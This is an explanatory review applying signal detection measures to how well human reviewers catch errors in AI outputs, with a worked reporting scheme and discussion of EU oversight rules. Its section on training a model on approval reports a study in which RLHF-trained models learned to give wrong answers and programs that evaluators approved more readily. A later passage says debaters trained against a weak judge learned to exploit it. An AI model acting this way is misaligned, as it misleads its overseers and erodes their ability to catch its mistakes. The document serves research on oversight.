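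*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants checked answers that an AI had extracted from science news articles, such as the location of a study. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the original PDF, another had the three most relevant passages, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer. The experiment measured participants' accuracy, the share of answers they accepted, their decision time and their confidence.

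Accuracy and the share accepted are enough to recover both error rates if the base rate *p* is known. Writing *A* for accuracy and *R* for the share of answers rejected,

$$H = \frac{A + R - (1-p)}{2p}, \qquad F = \frac{R - A + (1-p)}{2(1-p)}$$

Suppose two groups of reviewers are both 80% accurate when 30% of answers are wrong. If the first group accepts 80% of the answers, it rejects 50% of the wrong ones (its hit rate) and 7% of the correct ones (its false-alarm rate). If the second accepts 60%, its rates are 83% and 21%. The second group catches far more errors, although its *d'* is only slightly higher (1.8 against 1.5).

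### Training a model on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people approve of, usually with an automated system judging the outputs in their place. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes outputs more convincing without making them more correct. Thirty-five people judged answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged programs, with ten minutes for each. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

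For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward signals. One imitated people's judgments on that same task, and the other imitated general preferences from a public site where users compare chatbots. For programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because a pilot study had found that evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own.

After training, evaluators approved far more of the wrong outputs. Wen and colleagues give these miss rates and the overall error rates, but not the false-alarm rates. We can estimate those because training barely changed how often the model was correct. When an evaluator newly approves a wrong output, both the approval rate and the error rate go up. When she newly approves a right output, approvals go up and errors go down by the same amount. Adding the two changes therefore leaves only the wrong outputs:

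$$\text{change in approval} + \text{change in error} = 2q \times \text{change in miss rate}$$

where *q* is the share of outputs that are wrong. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points, errors by 14.4 and the miss rate by 18.3, so about 78% of the programs were wrong. The false-alarm rate then follows from the overall error rate.

| Task and reward | Hit rate, before → after | Estimated false-alarm rate | Estimated *d'* | Estimated *c* |
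|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments on the same task | 59% → 35% | 44% → 53% | 0.4 → −0.5 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Questions, general preferences | 53% → 30% | 38% → 36% | 0.4 → −0.2 | 0.1 → 0.4 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 70% → 52% | 37% → 38% | 0.9 → 0.4 | −0.1 → 0.1 |

These figures are rough because Wen and colleagues measured the miss rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, and they counted "unsure" as a rejection. After the model was trained, evaluators rejected wrong answers less often but rejected correct answers almost as often as before. If they had only become readier to approve, both rates would have fallen, so they seem to have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the first reward, they were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than guessing.

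The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official tests. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test, even though it passed 58% of the official ones.

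Evaluators more often said they were 100% confident in wrong answers to the questions after the model's training. The way they were paid discouraged them from choosing "unsure", so Wen and colleagues warn against treating the stated confidence as a probability.

Both were small models from 2023, with seven billion parameters each. The reward mattered more than the training method. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being correct, its outputs misled people far less often.

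### Critiques and citations

OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to help evaluators by pointing out problems in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested it on code in which contractors had planted subtle bugs and on code with natural errors that a person had already caught. CriticGPT found substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors who spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, but it also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. They reported invented or trivial problems more often than contractors working alone, but less often than CriticGPT.

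A lower threshold for reporting bugs would produce more reports of both real and invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues could deliberately produce the same trade-off by making the model's critiques longer, which traces out something like an ROC curve. Contractors working with CriticGPT did better than any point on the model's own curve, so the combination had greater sensitivity than the model alone. It is unclear whether it also had greater sensitivity than the contractors alone. Nobody gave accept-or-reject verdicts on sound code, so *d'* can't be calculated.

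McAleese and colleagues took answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless, and kept those in which CriticGPT claimed to see a problem. Contractors who read its critiques agreed that 24% of these answers had a substantial problem. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. Some of the increase must reflect real errors, but the comparison doesn't show how much, because CriticGPT had singled out the answers behind the 24% figure and critiques may also make people more willing to find fault.

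*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that assistance can raise reviewers' sensitivity. In the study, 66 law students checked debt collection cases against seven legal requirements. The students judged court filings rather than AI outputs, but the task of finding defects in long documents is much the same. They did half of the 408 reviews with an AI assistant that recommended a verdict on each requirement and highlighted the supporting passages.

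| Type of defect | Defective cases | Hit rate, alone → assisted | False-alarm rate | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should block the judgment | 11 | 73% → 82% | 18% → 9% | 1.5 → 2.3 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 61% → 94% | 7% → 9% | 1.8 → 2.9 | 0.6 → −0.1 |
| Needs an amended filing | 44 | 86% → 89% | 31% → 18% | 1.6 → 2.1 | −0.3 → −0.2 |

Sensitivity rose for all three types of defect. For the first and third, hits rose and false alarms fell, which a shift in threshold alone could not have caused. There are too few defects to establish the gain for any one type, but accuracy across all requirements rose significantly, by 5.3 points, and reviews took a quarter less time. The website marked any requirement left unfinished after ten minutes as satisfied, which would have made the slower, unassisted students miss some defects and made the assistant look more helpful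 than it was.

Part of the gain may also come from students adopting the assistant's verdicts, since it was more accurate than unassisted students on every requirement. But assisted students corrected most of its mistakes and were slightly more accurate than it was on six of the seven requirements. The highlighted passages probably helped because they led students to evidence they could check, whereas the comments in the assertion experiment only restated what was already on the screen.

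Worledge and colleagues also found that the court had accepted all 92 requests for judgment they examined, including six with defects that should have blocked them. Court staff have about four minutes for each case, and these records can't show whether staff would have recognised the defects with more time.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people choose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments, before and after reading an exchange or taking part in one. About half started with a false general belief about the topic, which made the false statement more attractive.

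Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, who argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. Accuracy on a choice between two statements converts directly into sensitivity, and for the debate group *d'* was −0.3 before the debate and 0.3 after it. This improvement is statistically significant, but just over half of it was recovery from a starting accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply that 92 people read these debates, and with so few, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing or than the 48.8% reached with the single adviser.

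Combining several people's answers worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped the participants and weighted each vote by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further.

Confidence was also a better guide to accuracy here than in the two programming experiments. Participants who read debates were right 61% of the time. They reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 in 28% of their judgments, and 75% of those were right. They were therefore this confident in about 34% of their right answers and 18% of their wrong ones, though anyone who trusted only the confident answers would still be wrong a quarter of the time.

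An earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that people were more accurate and had better-calibrated confidence after a debate than with a single adviser. People who already held mainstream views benefited most. People sceptical of the scientific consensus had similar results with both methods, although debate reduced their overconfidence. Debate may therefore be least helpful to people who hold a wrong belief most firmly.

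Researchers have also begun to train models through debate, which again raises the problem that Wen and colleagues found. Carro and colleagues cite one study in which debaters trained with a weaker model as judge learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and another in which debate training led to less of this exploitation than a standard method did. Neither result shows what would happen with human judges.

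### Skill, task and AI

Reviewers missed hidden flaws in every experiment here with an available hit rate, but the results vary too much to give a typical human *d'*. Unassisted law students reached 1.5 to 1.8, while programmers judging assertions reached 0.6. The students had 80 minutes of training and a checklist that named each requirement. The programmers who missed silent defects mostly failed to think of the right thing to test. A checklist may explain the difference, since it lists what to test, but no experiment has compared reviewers with and without one on the same AI outputs.

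The evidence is mixed on whether experience helps reviewers. In the study of silent defects, beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that programming experience, knowledge of Python or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. The assertions in their study were single lines about short functions, so experience may have helped less.

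Whether reviewers lean towards accepting or rejecting also varies. Programmers leaned towards accepting assertions overall, but towards rejecting the ones about matching brackets. The law students leaned differently depending on the type of defect, within the same cases. An employer therefore can't assume that reviewers are too trusting and that a general warning will correct for it.

A reviewer's score also depends on the AI whose work she checks. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, between 71% and 76% of evaluators made more errors on the trained model's answers to questions than on the untrained model's, and 90% made more errors on the trained model's programs. The evaluators had the same skills and time limits for both models. A team that measures its reviewers' sensitivity on one model needs to test them again if it switches to another model or retrains the first on those reviewers'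 approvals.

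## Detection measures as standard scores in oversight evaluations

Studies of human reviewers often omit a number needed to compare their results, usually the false-alarm rate. Several researchers have proposed scores that would allow this comparison, both for people who oversee AI systems and for AI systems that judge their own answers.

### Proposals

Langer, Baum and Schlicker make the most general case, arguing that signal detection theory can help explain what makes people better or worse at detecting unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. To score the detection of unfairness, a tester has to choose a standard of fairness, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 45 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. An AI system shortlists 30 men and 20 women, all of them qualified. The list is unfair if fairness means shortlisting the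 same share of each group, but fair if it means giving qualified people in each group the same chance, because the AI picked two thirds of the qualified applicants in both. An overseer who rejects the list scores a hit under the first standard and a false alarm under the second. The test also requires many applications, because an overseer can't see this kind of unfairness in a single decision. If each verdict covers 200 applications, a test with 200 verdicts needs 40,000 applications.

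*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* applies *d'* and *c* to job candidates who check an AI's draft. To pass, a candidate must both catch the errors and leave correct content alone, and a strong result on one can't make up for a weak result on the other. The same approach applies to decisions about rules, where refusing a request that breaks no written rule counts as a false alarm. Because one task contains only a few errors, the paper recommends estimating *d'* across several tasks. The paper's evidence comes from simulated candidates, and its authors work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing the test as a commercial product.

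A debate between two AI systems could also produce these scores. If the judge marked each claim as true or false and gave her confidence, one debate would produce dozens of verdicts instead of one. A tester could calculate *d'* and meta-*d'* from these verdicts and separately record whether the judge picked the right winner, since she could mark 19 of 20 claims correctly and still pick the wrong side if the outcome depended on the twentieth.

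Both scores are easy to misread. A judge with a high meta-*d'* can still be poorly calibrated. An unbiased judge with a *d'* of 1 gets 69% of claims right, not 75%, when she marks them one at a time. She would get 76% if she saw a true claim beside a false one and had to pick the true one.

Richard and Philippe Servajean, in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, want meta-*d'* to be the usual measure of how well an AI system's confidence separates its own right answers from its wrong ones. They tested three models from 2025 on three tasks with two possible answers each, such as judging whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. On that task, GPT-5 performed much better than the models from DeepSeek and Mistral, with more than twice their *d'*. But its M-ratio, which measures how well a model uses what it knows to judge its answers, was not clearly higher by their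 standard for a difference that matters in practice. All three models had M-ratios between 0.5 and 1 on every task.

Servajean and Servajean also checked whether the models changed their response bias, *c*, when a prompt described one answer as risky. All three shifted it in the sensible direction. A company that uses a model as an overseer could run the same check by telling it that missed flaws are harmful.

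Their recommendation suits AI systems better than people, because they could collect 10,000 to 20,000 decisions from each model on each task.

### What studies of reliance report

Raees and Papangelis counted the measures in their 22 studies of people who use AI advice:

| Measure | Studies |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance (following wrong advice) | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | 10 |
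| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | 9 |
| Under-reliance (rejecting right advice) | 8 |
| Agreement with the AI | 8 |
| Switching after seeing the AI's answer | 8 |
| Self-rated confidence | 8 |

The common measures don't include *d'* or *c*, but many of these researchers already have the data to calculate them. Over-reliance in its usual form is the miss rate, and under-reliance is the false-alarm rate. At least five studies measured over-reliance but not under-reliance. Researchers could also calculate AUROC2 for the eight studies that asked about confidence, if those studies recorded a rating for every decision. Raees and Papangelis classify confidence as a subjective measure of people's experience, alongside trust and mental demand.

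The choice of measure may explain some of the conflicting results in this field. Changing the task or interface improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five, and had no clear effect in six. A change that only makes people more willing to follow the AI reduces under-reliance and increases over-reliance. Researchers would call such a change a success if they reported only under-reliance and a failure if they reported only over-reliance.

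Twenty of the 22 studies used lay participants, so even complete scores from them would be a poor guide to how well professional overseers perform.

### What European law and guidance require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. The European Commission's online text of *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in a form that enables overseers to understand its capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. Article 14 doesn't specify a detection score or a minimum hit rate. It also doesn't mention the opposite mistake, rejecting sound outputs, so a company that measured only over-reliance would be following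 the wording closely.

Awareness of a bias is hard to verify. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, discuss how hard it is to enforce the Act's awareness requirement and argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A reviewer could pass a quiz on automation bias and still approve nearly everything, which her *c* and hit rate would show.

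Signal detection theory can estimate the effect of one rule in Article 14. When a system identifies someone from biometric data such as a face, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Suppose each person rejects 70% of false matches and 15% of true ones, which gives a *d'* of 1.56 and a *c* of 0.26. If their errors are independent, at least one of them will reject 91% of the false matches and 28% of the true ones, which gives the pair a *d'* of 1.93 and a *c* of −0.38. Adding the second person therefore increases sensitivity somewhat but also makes rejection much more likely. If both people tend to make errors on the same faces, the gain in sensitivity will be smaller.

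These obligations do not apply yet. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

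Those standards could specify how to test overseers, but they were unfinished in mid-2026, when Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* said work on them was continuing. The European draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant. They suggest starting with a checklist and testing overseers directly where the checklist gives no clear answer.

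Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has gone further towards testing. Its *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which is not legally binding, recommends a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that organisations can evaluate their overseers. In one example, an AI system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark it as wrong and supply the correct dose. Requiring the correct dose is a good safeguard because a doctor who rejected everything would not pass. But AESIA doesn't suggest a score or ask anyone to count how often doctors change doses that were already right.

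### A reporting scheme

An evaluation should report enough for readers to calculate the scores themselves and judge whether those scores apply elsewhere. Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to draft letters that settle or refuse claims, and has ten reviewers who accept or reject the drafts. The insurer tests the reviewers on 200 flawed and 200 sound drafts. Each reviewer judges a different set of 40, which takes under three hours at four minutes per draft.

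| What to report | The insurer's result | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 140 of 200, or 70% (95% interval 63% to 76%) | Whether review gives customers enough protection |
| False-alarm rate | 30 of 200, or 15% (11% to 21%) | How many staff to assign to redoing drafts |
| *d'* | 1.56 (1.28 to 1.84) | Whether to invest in training, tools or more time |
| *c* | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) | Whether to change the instructions on when to reject |
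| Base rate at work | 5%, from 30 flaws in 600 drafts checked at random | How many flaws to expect |
| Costs assumed | One missed flaw = 20 needless rejections | Where the threshold should be |
| AUROC2, beside *d'* | 0.68 (0.62 to 0.74); about 0.74 would be ideal for this *d'* | Whether to recheck doubtful verdicts |
| Calibration | 86% confident on average, 78% right | Whether to use stated percentages in cost calculations |
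| Source of the flaws | 100 from the AI (69 caught), 100 planted (71 caught) | Whether planted flaws can stand in for real ones |
| Time allowed | Four minutes, as at work | How many drafts to give each reviewer |

The report should also give the date, the version of the AI system and what the reviewers knew about the base rate. The intervals treat all verdicts as independent, so they are somewhat too narrow if some reviewers are much better than others.

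The insurer's reviewers reject only about 8% of drafts at work, although their test results imply 18% at the real base rate. If their *d'* is the same on the test and at work, their *c* at work is about 0.78, and they catch half of the flaws instead of the 70% they caught on the test. The table compares the insurer's options for 1,000 drafts, 50 of them flawed. Costs are in units of one needless rejection, rounded to the nearest ten.

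| Situation | Flaws missed | Sound drafts rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Reviewers at work now | 25 | 56 | 560 |
| Reviewers as in the test | 15 | 143 | 440 |
| Same *d'*, best threshold | 10 | 216 | 420 |
| *d'* of 2, best threshold | 8 | 157 | 310 |

Review already removes nearly half of the cost of flawed letters, before counting the reviewers' time. If reviewers rejected drafts as readily at work as they did in the test, the insurer would save another 120 units. Moving from there to the ideal threshold would save only about 20 more, so the insurer doesn't need to find it exactly. To save more after that, the insurer would have to raise *d'*, perhaps by displaying the relevant policy clause beside each draft.

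The uncertainty in *d'* doesn't change this advice. At either end of its interval, moving from the present threshold to the best one would save roughly 115 to 150 units. But the number of rejected drafts would more than triple, from 81 to about 256 per 1,000. If the claims department can't redo that many, a needless rejection costs more than the insurer assumed, and the best threshold would reject fewer drafts.

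AUROC2 alone doesn't show whether rechecking is worthwhile, so the insurer should also estimate how many flaws it would find. Suppose that in the test, reviewers gave low confidence ratings to 20 of the 60 flawed drafts they accepted and 26 of the 170 sound ones. If the same proportions hold in everyday work, the insurer would recheck about 145 accepted drafts in every 1,000 and find about eight flaws. Catching those eight is worth as much as avoiding about 160 needless rejections, so rechecking is worthwhile if a recheck costs less than redoing a draft.

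The calibration result needs more caution because it depends on the share of outputs that are flawed. Reviewers were 8 points overconfident on a test where half the drafts were flawed. At work, most drafts are sound and reviewers accept most of them, so about 92% of their verdicts are right. If they still felt 86% confident on average, they would be underconfident by 6 points. Training them to be less confident based on the test would make them less calibrated at work.

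If a regulator required a minimum score in such a report, for example a *d'* of 1.5, the insurer could reach it by replacing subtle flaws with obvious ones, without any reviewer improving. A fair minimum would require a shared, secret set of outputs for each kind of work, and someone would have to update each set as AI systems changed. Requiring companies to publish the full report is more practical for now, since outsiders could at least see where the flaws came from and how long reviewers had to find them.

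### Objections to the scheme

An overseer can notice a flaw and still fail to prevent harm. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task and intervention as a separate process, which also requires an action that is available in time and addresses the risk. In the experiment with silent defects in code, programmers noticed 32 defects but fixed only 28. If the insurer's reviewers reject 70% of flawed drafts but managers send out a tenth of those unchanged to meet deadlines, the insurer will stop only 63% of flawed drafts.

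The insurer should therefore record what happened after each rejection. It still needs the detection scores, because the 63% could equally come from less able reviewers whom nobody overrules. Training would be the right response to that problem, but it would not stop managers from ignoring rejections. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations sometimes blame overseers for failures they had no power to prevent. Separate figures for detection and intervention would make this harder.

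***d'* doesn't show whether reviewers miss rare, severe errors.** Suppose 20 of the insurer's 200 flawed drafts wrongly refuse to pay for urgent medical treatment, and the reviewers caught nine of these and 131 of the other 180. If they had caught none of the 20 and 140 of the rest, *d'* would still be 1.56, because the total caught would be the same.

No adjustment to *d'* solves this, so the insurer should report severe flaws separately, with counts. Catching nine out of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 66% for the catch rate. The interval is wide, but even its upper end is clearly too low for errors of this kind. To show that reviewers catch more than 90% of severe flaws, the insurer would need 29 catches in a row.

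*Measuring the Human Contribution* caps a candidate's result after a serious failure, however good the rest of the work is. Some licensing examinations also fail candidates for certain critical errors. Such a cap can make a short test erratic. In simulations with one task for each skill, a candidate who made a single careless mistake failed the whole test. With two shorter tasks for each skill, one careless mistake was no longer enough to fail the whole test, but a candidate who leaked private information still failed in the areas concerned with risk.

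**A score no longer holds once the model changes.** A *d'* describes particular people judging particular outputs from a particular system, so *Measuring the Human Contribution* treats a new model as a new version of the test and requires designers to check every task again. Even a small change to the materials can affect how often the model errs. When the test's designers added six facts to one task to close gaps, the rate at which the model made a characteristic mistake fell from nine in ten to four in ten, although the task was no different for a person.

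The insurer could retest whenever the AI changes, but a small retest would detect only a large drop. With 50 flawed and 50 sound drafts, *d'* would have to fall by about 0.6 to differ significantly from the original result. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training a model on approval made its errors harder to spot. Their results imply a fall in *d'* of about 0.5 for programs, which a retest with 100 drafts would probably miss.

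Some of the retest should use drafts from the old model that the reviewers haven't seen. If reviewers do as well as before on these but worse on the new model's drafts, the new model's flaws are harder to see. If they do worse on both, the reviewers have changed, or they are working under worse conditions. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests, or whether a change of staff should also trigger one.

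Overseers may learn to spot planted errors. The insurer's reviewers caught 71 of 100 planted flaws and 69 of 100 that the AI had produced itself. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the 95% interval for the difference (planted rate minus the rate for the AI's own flaws) runs from −11 to +15 percentage points. Repeating the comparison in each test would show whether the planted flaws were becoming easier to recognise. If they were, the insurer should base its estimates on the AI's own flaws and replace the planted ones.

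Reviewers may also behave differently because they know they are being tested. AESIA wants organisations to use forced errors only in test environments, because a planted error in live work could cause a real one. But this means the test may show how reviewers perform when they are most alert. To test reviewers during normal work, an insurer could have its software hold back every planted draft, whatever the reviewer decided. It would have to make sure the hold was reliable before planting anything dangerous.

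Few evaluations have enough data to measure confidence. The insurer's reviewers made 90 mistakes in total, enough to estimate a rough AUROC2 for the team, but each reviewer made about nine, too few to rank individuals.

Asking for a confidence rating takes only a few seconds, though, and the data can become useful later. With a four-point scale, an evaluator needs to publish only 16 counts, one for each combination of flawed or sound, accepted or rejected, and confidence rating. Other researchers could then combine the results with those of similar tests, as long as they analysed each test separately before averaging, which avoids the inflation caused by mixing tests of different difficulty.
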